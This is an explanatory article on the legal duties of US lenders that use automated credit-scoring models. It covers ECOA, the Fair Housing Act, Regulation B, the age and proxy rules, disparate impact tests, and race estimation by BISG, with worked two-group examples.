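# Legal duties on lenders to meet several fairness criteria at once in automated credit decisions

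## How automated credit decisions work and which laws govern them

In an automated credit decision, a lender relies wholly or largely on a statistical model to grant, refuse or price a loan. The model uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. Lenders use such models for mortgages, credit cards, car loans and business loans, and American lenders have relied on them for decades. The same model is subject to several bodies of law, including anti-discrimination statutes, bank supervision and rules on what a lender must tell applicants it turns down. A change to the model that helps a lender comply with one rule can make it harder to comply with another, so lenders must consider the rules together.

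### From application to score

A credit score is a number that predicts how a person will behave as a borrower. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that writes most federal rules on consumer lending, lists the usual factors in *What is a credit score?*. They include the person's record of paying bills, current debts, the number, type and age of loan accounts, the share of available credit in use, recent applications, and any foreclosure, bankruptcy or debt in collection. Most scores run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means a lower risk. Each person has more than one score because the result depends on the model, the source of the data and the day of the calculation.

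The simplest kind of model is a table of points. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) bank examination manual that dates from March 2007, describes how it works. The lender assigns points to items on the application form, such as income, length of employment, time at the current address and whether the applicant rents or owns, and adds them up. Suppose a lender gives 60 points for five years with the same employer, 40 for owning a home and 110 for an income above a certain level. An applicant who meets the employment and income conditions but rents scores 170.

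Developers set the points using data on past loans. They divide a sample of earlier borrowers into those who repaid and those who did not, then measure how well each item distinguishes the two groups. Items that distinguish them better get more points. Newer machine-learning models replace the sum with a formula in which the effect of one item can depend on the others, but they still estimate each applicant's risk.

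A lender can build its own model, buy one, or combine the two. The best-known scores for sale are FICO scores, named after the Fair Isaac Corporation. They rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months, using files from three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. The bureaus introduced a rival, VantageScore, in 2006. Many of the scores that lenders buy are not sold to consumers, as the CFPB noted in *The impact of differences between consumer and creditor purchased credit scores*, so applicants cannot always see the score that a lender sees.

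Errors and gaps in the data directly affect the score. The FDIC gives the example of a card issuer that does not report its customers' credit limits to the bureaus. The model may then use a customer's highest past balance in place of the missing limit. This makes the customer appear to be using more of their available credit than they are, which lowers their score.

### From score to approval and price

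A credit score only ranks applicants. The lender chooses a cutoff, approving applicants who score above it and refusing those below. Each bank sets its own cutoff according to how much risk it will accept, so an applicant can be approved at one bank and refused at another with the same score. Some card lenders use two scores, commonly one based on the application form and one from a credit bureau. They approve applicants who pass both cutoffs, refuse those who fail both, and use past loss rates to decide on those who pass only one.

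A little arithmetic shows where a cutoff might come from. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant repays and *r* the interest charged over the life of the loan. If a defaulter pays back nothing, the lender expects to receive *p*(1 + *r*) for every dollar it lends. Leaving aside its other costs, it breaks even or better when

*p*(1 + *r*) ≥ 1.

A lender that charges everyone 10% therefore needs *p* to be at least 1/1.10, or about 0.91, and sets its cutoff at the corresponding score. A lender that varies its rate can instead solve the same condition for the rate, *r* ≥ 1/*p* − 1. It then has to charge at least 5.3% to someone with a 95% chance of repaying, and at least 25% to someone with an 80% chance. Real lenders' figures differ because they recover part of their bad debts and have to pay for staff and funding, but the rate they need rises with risk in a similar way.

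Regulators call this second approach risk-based pricing. In a 2010 rule in the Federal Register, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) defined it as setting or adjusting the terms of credit to reflect a particular consumer's risk of nonpayment. Risk-based pricing matters legally because a lender can also treat approved borrowers unfairly, by charging them too high a rate, and they may have a claim.

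### The two American statutes

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, at first to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 it added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law. Lawyers call such traits protected characteristics. The Act now forbids discrimination on these grounds in "any aspect of a credit transaction", including approval, the interest rate, the credit limit and debt collection.

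The Act defines credit broadly, as any right to put off paying a debt, whether the borrower is a household or a company. The CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* applies this definition even to a hospital that lets a patient pay later, although such a creditor is exempt from some of the paperwork. The commentary also confirms that the Act applies whether the lender evaluates applicants by a loan officer's judgement or by a scoring system. The Act also covers discrimination based on the people around the applicant, so a lender may not refuse a mortgage because of the race of other residents in the neighbourhood, whatever the applicant's own race.

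Regulation B implements the Act. The Federal Reserve first wrote it, and Congress gave the task to the CFPB in 2010. The regulation binds nearly all creditors. Those exempt from it, mainly certain car dealers, are still subject to the Act itself. The CFPB amended the regulation in April 2026, most notably by removing the test for unjustified group disparities.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 is older and narrower. Its lending provision, set out in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in residential real estate-related transactions* (2023), covers loans to buy, build, improve, repair or maintain a home, and any loan secured by residential property. The provision originally applied to banks and other firms that made real estate loans, and barred them from discriminating by race, colour, religion or national origin. Congress added sex in 1974. In 1988 it rewrote the provision to include disability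 ("handicap" in the statute) and familial status, which chiefly means having children under 18 at home. The rewritten provision also applies to firms that buy home loans, including those that buy mortgages from banks.

A mortgage lender must comply with both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers discrimination based on marital status and age, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers discrimination based on disability and children in the household. A credit card issuer normally has to comply only with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

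### Who enforces them

Which agency enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act depends on the type of lender. According to the Justice Department, for banks with less than $10 billion in assets, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency handles national banks and federal savings associations, the Federal Reserve handles other banks that belong to its system, and the FDIC handles state-chartered banks outside it. The CFPB examines larger banks and many lenders that are not banks. Federal credit unions have their own regulator. The FTC has authority over lenders that the U.S. Code does not assign to a specialised agency, which makes it important for finance companies and online lenders without a bank charter.

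Under the U.S. Code's *Civil liability* section, a bank regulator must refer a matter to the Attorney General if it has reason to believe that a lender has engaged in a pattern or practice of unlawfully denying or discouraging applications.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Attorney General and private plaintiffs can enforce the Fair Housing Act, but the CFPB has no power to supervise lenders under it. In its July 2026 examination procedures, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, the CFPB instructs examiners who find a possible violation to consult headquarters about a referral to HUD or the Justice Department. A bank examiner, HUD, the Justice Department and an unsuccessful applicant's lawyer could therefore all review the same mortgage model, and they might apply different tests.

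Applicants can also sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but routine examinations by regulators probably influence lenders more. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how financial firms test their models for discrimination. The interviewees named examinations as the main reason for this testing, well ahead of private lawsuits. Examiners can ask to see the tests even if no one has complained, whereas the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission mostly waits for a worker to complain.

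### Why sellers of scores may fall outside

The firm that builds a credit score is often not the lender, and the statutes apply mainly to the lender. Regulation B defines a creditor as a person who "regularly participates in a credit decision" in the ordinary course of business, including by setting the terms. A company that calculates a score and sells it leaves the decision to its customer. Black and colleagues therefore place credit score vendors outside fair lending law's coverage.

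Whether a vendor counts as a creditor is less clear than this suggests, and depends largely on how its product works. The Act's definition also includes anyone who regularly arranges credit, and the CFPB counts a prospective buyer of loans as a creditor if it influences the credit decision by indicating which loans it will buy. A vendor that also recommends the cutoff, and whose customers follow the recommendation automatically, seems closer to a participant in the decision than one that only supplies a score.

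A lender may use a scoring system from another firm, but to rely on the legal standard for a statistically sound system, it must check the system against its own loans once it has enough of them. The details of bureau scores are mostly confidential, which the FDIC lists as one of their disadvantages. A bank can therefore be responsible for a model without fully knowing how it works.

### Four demands on one model

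Taken together, the American rules make four demands on a lender that uses a scoring model:

- Do not use a protected characteristic to decide, openly or through a stand-in.
- Do not cause group disparities that you cannot justify, wherever the law still imposes this test.
- Predict repayment well.
- Give refused applicants the specific reasons.

The European Union imposes similar demands through its equal-treatment directives, the General Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act, and Britain does so through the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law.

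The demands differ in source and reach. The third, for example, comes partly from bank supervisors, who worry that a bad model will leave a bank with loans that fail, and partly from a clause in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act about the use of age in scoring. A lender has to satisfy all four together because they apply to the same model, not because any American statute combines them into one duty.

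The laws governing credit decisions set legal tests, which differ from statistical metrics. A metric is a quantity that anyone can compute from a table of outcomes, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. To apply a legal test, a court or an examiner must judge whether, for example, a disparity has an adequate justification, and may consider many kinds of evidence. Even where Congress used statistical language, it did not set a numerical threshold. The clause on age requires a credit system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound", and Regulation B adds that developers must use accepted statistical principles, but neither names a measure of accuracy or a minimum score. The CFPB's commentary also does not specify how often a lender must recheck its model.

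One lawyer told Black and colleagues that there were "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators, and an engineer said that any reasonable method of testing would do. Lenders therefore choose their own metrics to stand in for the legal tests, and their choices differ. Whether a given metric represents a given test well is debatable, and much of the difficulty in this field arises because metrics that each seem to represent a test fairly give conflicting results for the same model.

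### An example with two groups

An invented example illustrates such disagreements. Groups A and B differ in one protected characteristic, and each has 1,000 members, all of whom apply for the same loan. If the lender approved everyone, 900 people in group A and 700 in group B would repay, so the groups' base rates of repayment are 90% and 70%. A base rate is the share of a group that would repay, or default, if everyone in it got the loan.

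Base rates can differ between groups that are equally honest and careful with money. People with lower incomes, or with no savings to cover a lost job or a medical bill, default more often, and past discrimination may be part of the reason one group has less to fall back on. The model uses only the applicants' records, which do not show these causes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
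| Would repay | 900 | 700 |
| Would default | 100 | 300 |
| **Approved** | **720** | **560** |
| Approved, and repay | 684 | 532 |
| Approved, and default | 36 | 28 |
| **Refused** | **280** | **440** |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 216 | 168 |
| Refused, and would have defaulted | 64 | 272 |

No real lender has a table as complete as this one. A lender can see whether the people it approved repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have, so the last two rows, and the base rates that depend on them, are always estimates. It also may not know which column an applicant belongs in, because Regulation B bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except in mortgage lending and a few other cases.

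## The ban on using protected characteristics and their proxies

A lender commits disparate treatment when it treats an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic, even if it does not dislike the group. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) defines discriminating against an applicant as treating them "less favorably than other applicants". If a bank finds that men in its records default more often than women and charges men more for that reason, it has used sex to set a price, and the accuracy of its records is no defense. Langenbucher (2022) explains in *Consumer Credit in The Age of AI* that a lender cannot defend disparate treatment by arguing that the trait was merely a useful signal of risk.

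### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence is a rule or model that openly uses the trait. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender "shall not take a prohibited basis into account in any system" for judging creditworthiness, apart from some listed exceptions. A scorecard that gives points for being married would break this rule on its face. In the preamble to its April 2026 amendments to the Code of Federal Regulations, the CFPB also treats asking about marital status or age without a permitted purpose as direct evidence that the lender may have considered the answer.

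Other cases depend on comparing similar applicants. For example, two people each score five points below the cutoff, and a loan officer waives the shortfall for the white applicant but not for the Black one. Nothing in the scorecard refers to race, but the lender now has to explain the difference. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* associates this risk mainly with staff using discretion alongside a score. It says that scoring systems themselves generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment". This is true in that a fixed formula gives the same score to the same inputs, but it does not address how the developer chose those inputs.

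A lender can also discriminate through a proxy, a neutral input that stands in for a protected characteristic because the two are closely correlated. Since the 2026 amendments, the commentary on Regulation B has allowed neutral criteria except where they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone has "designed or applied" them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of those characteristics. An input therefore breaks the rule only if it works as a stand-in and someone intended it to.

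The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the amendments set aside. Both sides accept that intentionally using a proxy for a protected characteristic is illegal, and they disagree mostly about neutral practices that nobody intended to be discriminatory.

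### What a lender may ask

Regulation B bans lenders from asking about race, sex and certain other traits, to keep them from learning and using this information. The main exceptions let regulators monitor lending. CFPB (2017) describes two for loans secured by a home, one under Regulation B itself and one under the rules that implement the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which make lenders report data on their applicants. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.5* adds certain small-business loans, for which lenders must record the ethnicity, race and sex of a firm's principal owners. In May 2026 the CFPB narrowed this last requirement, dropping agricultural loans, very small loans and merchant cash advances, and removing the finer categories of race and ethnicity (*12 CFR Part 1002*).

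A lender that lawfully holds data on protected characteristics still may not use the data to decide on a loan. It also may not penalize an applicant for refusing to provide the data. It can, however, use otherwise forbidden information in a self-test, which is a study of its own compliance with the Act.

The limits are looser for marital status. A lender may ask whether an applicant owes alimony, or who else is liable for a debt, even though the answers often reveal a present or former spouse.

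A card issuer that does not know its applicants' race because of these limits cannot directly check whether an input is closely correlated with race. Lenders instead estimate race from names and addresses. They call this proxy analysis, but they use this kind of proxy for testing, not as an input to the credit decision. Several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that lenders could continue using this method. The CFPB declined because it considered the requested guidance too detailed for a regulation.

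### The age rule

Age is the only protected characteristic that a lender may use as a variable in a scoring model. To do so, it needs a system that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". Regulation B sets four conditions:

- The developer derived the system by comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
- Its purpose is to judge creditworthiness in line with the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts down.
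- The developer built and validated it using accepted statistical principles.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it as necessary to keep its predictive power.

A lender might revalidate a system by comparing the share of late payers in each score band, or by checking whether recent applicants still resemble those in the original sample. A system that fails any of the four conditions counts as judgemental, like a loan officer's opinion, and is subject to stricter rules on age.

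Even a statistically sound scoring system may not give a negative value to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older. If the lender assigns points by age band, the oldest applicants must get at least as many as the most favoured younger band. Suppose a scorecard gives 20 points to people under 30, 35 to those from 30 to 44, and 50 to those from 45 to 61, and the lender's data suggest that 40 would be right for people of 62 and over. The lender must still give them at least 50. This makes the scorecard less accurate, because it overstates how likely older applicants are to repay, relative to the data. A 25-year-old has no similar protection, and the lender may mark them down for age as far as the statistics support.

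Some lenders split applicants by age and use a separate scorecard for each group. If one card covers people in their twenties or younger and another covers everyone else, the CFPB does not regard the system as scoring age, because the second card spans such a wide range. A system with a separate card for a narrow band of older people does score age, and the lender must ensure their age does not count against them as a class.

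In a judgemental system, a lender may consider age only where it bears on a specific question about the applicant. It may not reject someone for being 60, but it may ask whether their income will last until the loan ends. For example, an elderly applicant might not qualify for a 30-year mortgage with 5% down, but might qualify with a larger deposit or a shorter term. Any lender may favour applicants aged 62 and over.

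### Different rules for different traits

A single statute thus produces several different criteria, depending on the trait.

| Characteristic | As a variable in a scoring model | Permitted uses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Race, colour, religion, national origin, sex | No | Required monitoring; self-tests |
| Marital status | No | Checking a spouse's rights over the collateral |
| Age | Yes, in a sound system that does not penalise people of 62 or over | Judging a specific matter, such as how long income will last |
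| Income from public assistance | No | Judging how long the payments will continue |

Special purpose credit programs, which lend to groups with unmet credit needs, are a further exception. Some may require applicants to have a protected characteristic. Since the 2026 amendments, for-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex as a requirement.

The rules on using statistics also vary by characteristic. A lender must have statistical evidence to score age. When it assesses the reliability of income from part-time work, alimony, a pension or public assistance, it must look at the applicant's actual circumstances and may not rely on group averages. A scoring model can still comply by adding up all the income an applicant states, without discounting any of it. The lender also may not use statistics on how likely any category of people is to have children.

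Some of these provisions ban specific proxies by name, whatever the lender intended. A lender may not count it against an applicant that their only earnings come from a part-time job. Langenbucher notes that part-time work is often correlated with sex. A lender also may not consider whether the applicant has a telephone listing in their own name, presumably because many couples listed the phone under the husband's name. It may consider whether there is a phone in the home.

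These criteria restrict which inputs the model can use, or how many points it can assign to an input. None of them compares the results for two groups, so the lender in the earlier example could have met them all while approving 72% of group A and 56% of group B.

### When an input becomes a proxy

Most of the inputs that lenders and lawyers argue about are not on any list. Postcode is the classic case. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the example live in two postcodes. In the north live 800 members of group A and 200 of group B, and in the south the numbers are reversed. Within each group, people repay at the same rate wherever they live, 90% in group A and 70% in group B. A model that sees the postcode but not the group will find that 86% of northerners repay and only 74% of southerners:

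(800 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.86

(200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.7) / 1,000 = 0.74

The 12-point gap comes entirely from group membership. The model marks down everyone in the south, including 200 members of group A who repay as reliably as those in the north. A real postcode may also carry other information, such as the effect of a factory closure, and it would then predict repayment within each group too. A lender that knew its applicants' groups could separate the two effects by comparing repayment across postcodes within each group.

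Whether using the postcode is disparate treatment depends on why the lender uses it. A lender that marks down an area because of its residents' race breaks the ban on considering the race of an applicant's neighbours. If a developer includes postcodes because they predict default, and never considers race, the 2026 wording seems to allow it, even if postcodes are predictive only because they correlate with race.

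Surname is easier to judge because it may reveal ethnicity or religion, and it is hard to think of another reason why it would predict repayment. A developer who deliberately scores surnames would struggle to offer an innocent explanation. However, feeding in raw text from application forms that happens to include surnames is careless but not obviously intentional.

The university an applicant attended is plausibly linked to future earnings, but a degree from a women's college also identifies the applicant's sex almost perfectly. A lender that scores every university by its graduates' repayment record probably does not intend to disadvantage anyone by sex or race, so challenges to such inputs tend to focus on their effects, as in Massachusetts's 2025 settlement with the student lender Earnest.

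Immigration status almost inevitably correlates with national origin, since most people without American citizenship were born abroad. Regulation B still lets lenders consider it, because it may affect their ability to collect the debt. Lenders may distinguish a long-settled permanent resident from someone on a student visa, but they may not refuse applicants for coming from a particular country. A lender that checked visas only for Nigerians would therefore be treating people differently by national origin.

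Correlation alone, however high, does not make an input an illegal proxy. Langenbucher reaches the same conclusion about disparate treatment in general. A high correlation still matters as evidence, particularly if the input adds little to the prediction beyond the lender's other information.

The hardest case is a lender that adopts an input innocently, learns from a self-test that it works mostly as a proxy for race, and keeps it because it is profitable. One could call this intentional, since the lender now knows what it is relying on, or say that the lender merely tolerates a side effect. The commentary does not settle the point. When industry commenters asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, it declined and left the question to the courts.

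### The input fallacy

Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2022) that this approach is out of date. She says lawyers still inspect a model's inputs, as they did with simple scorecards, even though a flexible model with enough data can reconstruct what they have removed.

In the example, guessing an applicant's group from the postcode is right 80% of the time. The lender could add two more inputs, such as the applicant's usual shop and phone brand, each with the same 80–20 split and unrelated to the other inputs within each group. Of the people for whom all three inputs point to group A, 512 would belong to it and 8 would not, so guessing group A for them would be right 98.5% of the time. A rule that removed any input with an accuracy above 90% would keep all three, because each is only 80% accurate on its own. The model can use the combination without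 predicting anyone's group, because it only has to learn that the combination goes with repayment.

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing*, Gillis (2023) simulated a lender that prices mortgages by predicted default. Using applications from a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston dataset, she trained the model on 2,000 past customers and examined its predictions for 2,000 new ones. She concluded that nobody can rule out that such a model takes race into account, even if race is removed from the inputs.

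Gillis simulated the defaults in this exercise by modelling which applications lenders had turned down, then scaling the results to match published default rates. Any discrimination in those lenders' decisions would have carried over into the simulated defaults. The exercise is therefore better evidence that a model can recover a trait than of how large the disparities would be at a real bank.

Gillis also rejects the obvious remedies. Removing every proxy requires a workable definition of a proxy, and restricting models to a short list of approved inputs makes predictions less accurate and can entrench the disadvantage of people poorly served by conventional records. She proposes that regulators test the model's outcomes instead. Others still hope to improve how inputs are inspected. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical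 test for each model's inputs, drawn from employment law. However, a test that examines inputs one at a time could pass all three inputs in the example above.

A better model can widen gaps between groups even without recovering a hidden trait. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) used American mortgages from 2009 to 2013 to compare traditional statistical models of default with a machine-learning model. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, the new model also increased the differences in interest rates between groups. The economists attributed most of the change to the model's greater flexibility in linking ordinary inputs to default, and less to its ability to infer borrowers' race. This partly supports Gillis, because removing race did not prevent the disparities,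 but it suggests that inferring race may be the smaller part of the problem.

Later evidence shows that a model blind to race and sex can also err in a group's favour. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were less profitable than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform had treated both relatively favourably, though not necessarily intentionally.

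Even so, the ban provides a protection that these studies do not measure. It gives each applicant a claim against a lender that deliberately discriminates against them, whatever the lender's overall approval rates. A bank that refused a qualified woman because of her sex could not defend itself by showing that it approved as many women as men. Checking that a model contains no variable for race or sex is also fairly easy, and a lender that deliberately uses postcodes as a stand-in for either remains liable. The CFPB relied on this protection in 2026 when it told critics that neutral policies would still be illegal if they were "proxies or pretexts for discrimination".

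The CFPB was responding to critics of its draft rule, who had argued in their comments that intent is hard to prove, especially when a lender uses an automated model. An applicant usually sees neither the model nor the developers' notes, and the best evidence of purpose is likely to be in the lender's own tests. This may discourage lenders from checking whether an input tracks race, since a lender that never checks leaves less evidence that it knew.

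## The ban on unjustified group disparities

Under the disparate impact test, a lender can be liable for a neutral practice that harms a protected group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm. An applicant who sues on this basis needs statistics and evidence of what caused the disparity, but not proof of motive, such as the developers' notes. Federal agencies have been abandoning the test since 2025, but private plaintiffs still use it against mortgage lenders.

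### From hiring to lending

Courts first developed the legal test in employment cases. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, used high school diplomas and two aptitude tests to decide which workers could get its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade such requirements, whatever the employer's motive, unless related to job performance. Duke Power had no evidence that they were, and employees without diplomas were doing the same work satisfactorily.

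When Congress extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, its committees endorsed applying *Griggs* to credit. The Federal Reserve's 1977 version of Regulation B referred to an "effects test" for judging creditworthiness. The Act does not mention effects, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers them. Gano (2017), in *Disparate Impact and Mortgage Lending*, called the issue contentious. The CFPB removed the test from Regulation B in 2026 and now faces a second lawsuit over the removal, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

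### The three steps

In a suit over Wells Fargo's mortgage decisions, both sides agreed on how the test works. Judge James Donato described it in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Class Certification* (2025):

1. The plaintiff identifies a neutral policy, shows that it has a significant and disproportionate effect on a protected group, and proves that this policy caused the effect.
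2. The lender either rebuts those facts or gives a legally sufficient, non-discriminatory reason for the practice.
3. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative was available and would have served the lender's legitimate goals equally well.

In the two-group example, the challenged practice might be the score cutoff. A plaintiff from group B would start with the approval rates, 56% against 72%, and show that the cutoff produced the gap. The lender would reply with data showing that people below the cutoff default more often. The plaintiff might then present a model that also counts rent payments and approves more applicants from group B with no increase in losses.

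The former commentary on Regulation B gave a similar example. A minimum income requirement for an overdraft could exclude more women than men, but a lender could probably keep the requirement if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

How much the lender has to prove has changed over time. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*, a 1989 employment case, the Supreme Court required the employer only to produce evidence of a justification, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court that it was inadequate. Congress reversed this for employment in 1991. For housing, HUD wrote a rule in 2013 that made the defendant prove its justification. HUD issued a replacement in 2020, but a court blocked it before it took effect, and HUD restored the original rule in 2023. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting the rule and leaving the matter to the courts (HUD, 2026).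 The burden of proof decides the case when the evidence is evenly balanced, for instance when a lender's study of its own model is too small to show whether a disputed input predicts default.

### What *Inclusive Communities* decided

In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A Dallas nonprofit had sued the state agency that distributed tax credits for low-income housing, arguing that the agency approved too many projects in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a 5–4 majority, reasoned that the Act's wording covers the consequences of an action as well as its motive. He also noted that all nine federal appeals courts to consider the theory had accepted it by 1988, when Congress amended the Act without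 rejecting it.

Kennedy required plaintiffs to connect the disparity to a particular policy, a condition he called "robust causality", so that defendants are not liable for "racial disparities they did not create". He also warned that if statistics alone could establish liability, organisations might adopt numerical quotas to protect themselves, which would raise serious constitutional questions. The lender in the example could raise its ratio of approval rates from 0.78 to 0.8 by approving 16 more members of group B who had scored below the cutoff, but that would be disparate treatment.

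The nonprofit eventually lost. In 2016 the trial court ruled that it had not identified a specific policy that caused the disparity.

It is unclear how strict the robust causality requirement should be for credit scores. The two groups in the example have different base rates before the lender does anything. Excusing the lender because its model only passes on a difference it did not create would defeat most challenges to credit scores. It would also be hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power had not created North Carolina's segregated schools but was still liable for a diploma requirement that turned their effects into a barrier to better jobs. A reading closer to *Griggs* would require the plaintiff to show that the score, and not, for example, incomplete applications or a loan officer's discretion, led to the refusals. Whether the score predicts repayment would then be part of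 the lender's justification.

### Measuring the disparity

The most common measure is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. In the example it is

(560 / 1,000) / (720 / 1,000) = 560 / 720 ≈ 0.78.

A ratio of 0.78 is just below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from guidelines on hiring that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap could also count and a larger one might not. Neither of the two American lending statutes contains the rule. Many lenders use it as a warning sign, but a lender could comply with the law at a ratio of 0.78 or violate it at 0.85.

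The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. The lender in the example refuses 44% of group B and 28% of group A, so members of group B are 1.57 times as likely to be refused. The approval and refusal ratios differ more when a lender approves almost everyone. If it approves 98% of one group and 95% of another, the approval ratio is 0.97, but members of the second group are 2.5 times as likely to be refused.

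For scores or interest rates, where the outcome is not a yes or no, analysts often use the standardised mean difference. They subtract one group's average from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results vary. Suppose group A's average score is 700, group B's is 670, and the standard deviation within each group is 60. The standardised mean difference is (670 − 700) / 60 = −0.5. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the approval rates depend on the cutoff as follows.

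| Cutoff | Group A approved | Group B approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 640 | 84% | 69% | 0.82 |
| 700 | 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 760 | 16% | 7% | 0.42 |

A cautious lender could therefore fall well below the four-fifths mark while a more lenient lender using the same model stays above it. The standardised mean difference is −0.5 for both, which makes it better for comparing models but less informative about how many people a lender turns away.

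A test of statistical significance instead checks whether chance could plausibly explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 16-point gap in approval rates is about 7.5 standard errors, far beyond the conventional threshold of roughly two. With only 50 applicants in each group and the same approval rates, the gap would be about 1.7 standard errors, and chance would be a reasonable explanation. If a very large lender had 100,000 applicants in each group and approved 72% of one and 71% of the other, the gap would be highly significant even though the ratio of approval rates would be 0.99. A sensible analysis therefore reports both the size of the gap and its significance.

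The choice of comparison pool can matter more than the choice of measure. In the example, the ratio of the groups' approval rates is 0.78 among all applicants. Among only those who would repay, the ratio is 1.00, because the lender approves 76% of each group (684 of 900 in group A and 532 of 700 in group B). Nobody can directly observe who would repay, so experts approximate this second pool by using regression to compare applicants with similar incomes, debts and credit records.

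Controlling for creditworthiness can remove the effect in dispute. If plaintiffs claim that a credit score itself causes the disparity, comparing only applicants with equal scores will remove much of it. Lenders reply, with some reason, that a comparison without controls mixes strong and weak applications. Starting with the disparity among all applicants and then treating creditworthiness as part of the justification seems more consistent with *Griggs*, where the Court looked at diploma rates in the general population. Controls are still useful at the start for separating the challenged practice from other possible causes.

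### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders that may not ask applicants about race commonly estimate it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method combines a census table, which lists the racial composition of people with each common surname, with census data on where members of each group live. It uses the formula

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

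The formula assumes that, within a racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to where they live. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, ignoring other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to six of every 100,000 Black Americans and two of every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying each percentage by the matching neighbourhood figure gives 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is 3.6 / 4.4, or 82%. The analyst can classify everyone above a threshold, such as 80%, as Black, or count this applicant as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one.

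Errors in these estimates can hide a disparity. In the earlier postcode example, 80% of northerners belonged to group A and 80% of southerners to group B. If an analyst assigns all northerners to group A and all southerners to group B, and approval rates within each group are the same in both places, the results are:

- North, labelled group A: (800 × 0.72 + 200 × 0.56) / 1,000 = 68.8%
- South, labelled group B: (200 × 0.72 + 800 × 0.56) / 1,000 = 59.2%

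The estimated ratio is 59.2 / 68.8, or 0.86, while the true ratio is 0.78. The lender appears to clear the four-fifths mark because mixing the groups has made them look more alike.

Errors can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the lender approves 80% of group B's northerners, who are richer, and 50% of its southerners, for an overall approval rate of 56%. The analyst wrongly counts the successful northerners as members of group A. The estimated approval rates become 73.6% and 54.4%, and the ratio falls to 0.74. Misclassification is therefore most troublesome when the information used to guess race is also related to credit. Addresses are likely to have this problem, because neighbourhoods differ in both race and wealth.

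### The suit against Wells Fargo

Earlier lending suits often concerned pricing. *The Rise and Potential Fall of Disparate Impact Lending Litigation* describes private class actions and government investigations over practices that appeared to drive Black and Latino families into costlier mortgages. Many of these practices gave brokers or loan officers discretion over the price. Class actions became much harder in 2011, when the Supreme Court refused to let a group of women employees sue as a class in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes*. It held that a statistical gap was not enough to join claims about separate decisions by many managers.

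Automated underwriting, in which software assesses mortgage applications, seems to avoid this difficulty because it can apply the same rules to everyone. The plaintiffs in the Wells Fargo litigation relied on this argument. Claims Journal's *Wells Fargo Racial Disparity Case Heads to Class Action Decision* describes a Bloomberg analysis which found that in 2020 the bank approved 47% of Black homeowners who applied to refinance and 72% of white ones, a ratio of 0.65. Wells Fargo did not dispute the figures but attributed the gap to legitimate credit factors.

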